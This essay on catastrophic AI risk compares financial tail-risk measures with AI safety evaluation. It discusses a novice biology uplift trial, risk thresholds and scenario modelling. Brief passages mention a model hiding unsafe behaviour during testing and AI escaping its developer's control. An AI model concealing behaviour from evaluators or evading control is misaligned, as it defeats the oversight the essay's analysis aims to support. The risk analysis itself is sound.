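The catastrophe counts 100 times as much in ES as in the mean because ES averages over only the worst 1% of years. A rise in the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.101% would therefore cancel the measure's entire benefit to ES, while the chance would have to double before the mean returned to 150.

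Ten years of records would give little evidence of which column applied. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% if the measure leaves the yearly chance unchanged, 99.5% if it halves it and 98.0% if it doubles it. In all three cases, the most likely record is ten years of ordinary harm at 50 with no catastrophe.

The result also depends on how ES is defined. *R-BED* defines it as the average of all losses at or above VaR. Every year in the example has a loss at least as large as VaR, so this definition gives 150, the mean loss. Acerbi and Tasche warned about this shortcut in 2002. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), which also applies VaR and ES to AI, uses the integral from the first section and would give 5,100.

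### When small harms help to predict large ones

With asteroids, ordinary events do give information about catastrophes. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and modeled how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often much larger asteroids strike. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter. The extrapolation works because small and large impacts come from the same physical process. The extreme value methods in earlier sections likewise assume that the largest losses come from the same distribution as the smaller ones.

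Some AI harms may share causes in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, would also work against terrorists who use AI. Tightening those restrictions could reduce both small and large attacks, with or without AI. Better software patching could prevent both a minor theft and an attack on a power grid. For such measures, the third column of figures in the table is more plausible than the second.

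Many other measures reduce ordinary harm without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If banks ask customers to confirm unusual payments, fraud may fall by half, but this would not stop someone from making a pathogen or help against a model that escaped its developer's control. Knowing that harm fell overall is therefore less informative than knowing which measure caused the fall.

A safety measure can reduce ordinary harm while increasing the risk of catastrophic harm. Suppose 100 companies each use their own safety filter, and each filter fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. On average, one filter fails per day, and there is practically no chance that they all fail together. If the companies switch to one shared filter that fails on 0.5% of days, the average number of failures halves, but about twice a year all 100 companies lose their protection at once. Narayanan and Kapoor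 warn of this danger when many applications rely on one model, and compare it with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. *R-BED* recommends that stress scenarios include the failure of a shared component.

Past harm is also a poor guide if AI systems change. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal says that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current systems and not the future ones that worry people. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) explores models in which a system changes abruptly when a parameter passes a critical value. Near that value, a small change in the parameter can greatly alter the tail of the loss distribution. Perrier presents this link as a hypothesis, but if it is right, ordinary harm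 could remain low until shortly before a disaster.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Controlled experiments can measure average uplift, the help that AI gives a typical user, without relying on incomplete records. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without instructions and had to choose their own materials.

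Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to detect dangerous requests.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
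| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The result is evidence against the most alarming claims about novices. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but AI did not increase it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may have lacked the knowledge to notice the errors.

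But the trial had only nine completions in total, too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

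Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 63% of those without it. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

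Even a precise average would give little information about the few people who could do the most harm. Suppose AI enables one novice in 100 to complete the core tasks and makes no difference to the rest. A group of 77 novices would have a 46% chance of including no such person, and the expected completion rate would rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. A trial of this size could not detect that increase. But if 10,000 novices wanted to make a virus, AI would give 100 more of them the ability.

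The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. Prior biology experience did not change the effect of AI on the cell culture task, but all the participants were close to beginners, so this result does not settle the question.

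The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But the results may understate the danger, because the models date from mid-2025 and participants could use them only in 39 four-hour sessions after a short training course. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

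### Demanding evidence about the worst case

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that averages have a limited place in safety research, because work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has to limit the probability and size of the worst outcomes. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the tests it failed are more informative than the score. Navaie also warns that a model might hide unsafe behaviour during testing, a problem that engineers in other fields rarely face.

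To see whether researchers already work this way, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but all four were about attacking models or making them robust, so worst cases were already their subject. None of the ten cited independent verification of its central claim, which is the more telling finding because it holds for every paper, including those four. Ten papers assessed by one person are too few to describe the field, and Navaie presents the figures as a pilot for a larger study.

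Navaie compares alignment with commercial aviation, where engineers design for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't demonstrate such a rate, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. So engineers rely on an argument built from knowledge of how each part fails. Navaie does not propose the same number for AI, because researchers have neither data on how often catastrophes occur nor a complete list of the ways a model can fail. Instead, the evidence should be more stringent when the possible harm is more severe.

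This makes sense as a rule about who must provide evidence, but it does not settle when the evidence is enough. Navaie says that a developer should presume any catastrophic failure rate above zero to be unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Since no developer can show that the rate is zero, someone still has to decide how small a remaining risk is acceptable.

### Resilience without probabilities

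Narayanan and Kapoor reject that calculation for public policy because they think no one can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but there are no comparable past events for human extinction caused by AI, and no reliable theory from which to derive the probability, as there is for asteroids. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. The experts' 75th percentile was at least 100 times the forecasters' 25th percentile.

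In the invented example, an uncertainty of that size would far outweigh any change in ordinary harm. With ordinary harm at 100, ES is 600 if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.01% and 50,100 if it is 1%.

Past accuracy also cannot show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. These numbers are so large partly because the calculation assumes the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than any person makes. Bank supervisors have a similar problem when they check estimates of tail risk, although they receive a new result every day.

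Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to show that forecasters can overestimate rare risks without anyone noticing. Underestimates are also hard to detect before the event happens. After ten years without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave a yearly chance of one in a million and one who gave one in a thousand would have almost identical records.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities let the public track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can complement scenarios. This is a good reason to record forecasts that can be checked within a few years. It is less convincing for forecasts of the catastrophe itself, for which no track record exists.

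Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience rather than rely on probabilities. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another essay for the Knight Institute, recommends AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures work whatever the source of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on powerful models to hold for only a few months before similar models become widely available. A society that relied on such restrictions would then suffer greater damage. In terms of the invented example, restrictions could lower ordinary harm but make a rare failure worse.

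Their historical evidence is weaker on catastrophes. They note that security researchers have long had automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and that society adapted without restricting them. They admit that the adjustment was painful and that AI may again give attackers an advantage. But the earlier attacks cost money and companies could repair the damage, so recovery from a hacked website is little evidence that society could recover from an engineered pandemic.

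Resilience does not entirely remove the need for probabilities, either. Most of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor list, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help under almost any view of the future. But they also recommend cautiously promoting the open release of models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely such an AI is. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes their wider view, including the idea that policymakers can set some risks aside as speculative.

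### Risk thresholds and scenario models

Other researchers accept that the estimates are unreliable but think governments and companies should make them anyway. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose limits on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Most AI companies with safety policies had set capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, but relying mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

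A risk threshold can be a single expected value or a curve that limits the frequency of harm at each level of severity. In the invented example, the measure halves ordinary harm and expected harm falls from 150 to 100, so a company with a limit of 120 would now meet it. A curve would show that the yearly chance of a harm above 50,000 is still 0.1%. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries seem to prefer curves for risks to life, and the example shows why AI regulators should too.

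Limiting each developer's risk would not necessarily control the total risk. If ten developers each have an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 1% a year. A limit on estimated risk also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, a problem familiar from JPMorgan's VaR limit. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the arguments against risk thresholds, along with the difficulty of estimating the risks at all.

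SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to produce such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI as one framework that emphasises systematic risk modelling. The method is intended to cover the systemic risks the code names: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

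The method divides a scenario into steps. For a cyberattack, the expected annual damage is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The researchers first use historical rates and case studies to estimate each factor without AI, and an expert reviews the result. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. If 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises every factor by 20%, the damage rises to about $20.7 million, so small average effects can compound into a large one.

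Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. There are too few AI incident reports for a robust analysis, so the risk models rely on benchmarks and judgement.

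The cyber report states risk as expected annual damage, which, like FEMA's expected annual loss, is a mean. The range it gives around this figure reflects how uncertain the experts are, not how much damage varies from year to year. Suppose half the experts in the invented example put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.05% and the other half at 0.2%. With ordinary harm at 100, their estimates of the mean are 125 and 200. The 99th percentile of these estimates is 200, which could look like a worst case, but harm in a year with a catastrophe would be 50,100. A scenario model can produce a true loss distribution, but only if it also simulates good and bad years.

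### Where the comparison with finance fails

Banks can estimate VaR and ES because markets supply prices every day, and they can eventually detect a bad model by counting exceptions. For a catastrophe with no precedent, there is nothing comparable to count. Thirty years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance is below about 10%. Ruling out a chance above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years, and AI would certainly change in that time.

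The two fields also use the measure for different purposes. A bank holds capital so that it can absorb losses and keep operating. Even if it fails, others can take over its assets, as LTCM's rescuers did. No reserve can reverse the deaths of millions of people, and no one could usefully set aside an ES of 5,100, which in the example would also cover only a tenth of the catastrophe.

A bank that exceeds its risk limit can usually reduce its position, although UBS and JPMorgan found that this can take months in a bad market. A developer that has released a model's weights to the public cannot withdraw them, so if it discovers after release that it has breached a limit, it is too late to reverse the breach.

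*R-BED* sensibly recommends VaR or ES only where a defensible loss distribution exists, and otherwise a stress scenario with its assumptions listed and no probability attached. VaR or ES would suit a company that uses AI to process insurance claims and has years of data on the cost of errors. For an engineered pandemic, a stress scenario could show how many hospital beds or vaccine doses a country would lack. The test in *R-BED* is whether the system and the organisation could withstand the scenario. If they could not and the harm is irreversible, extra reserves will not help, and the remaining choices are to prevent the event or accept the risk.
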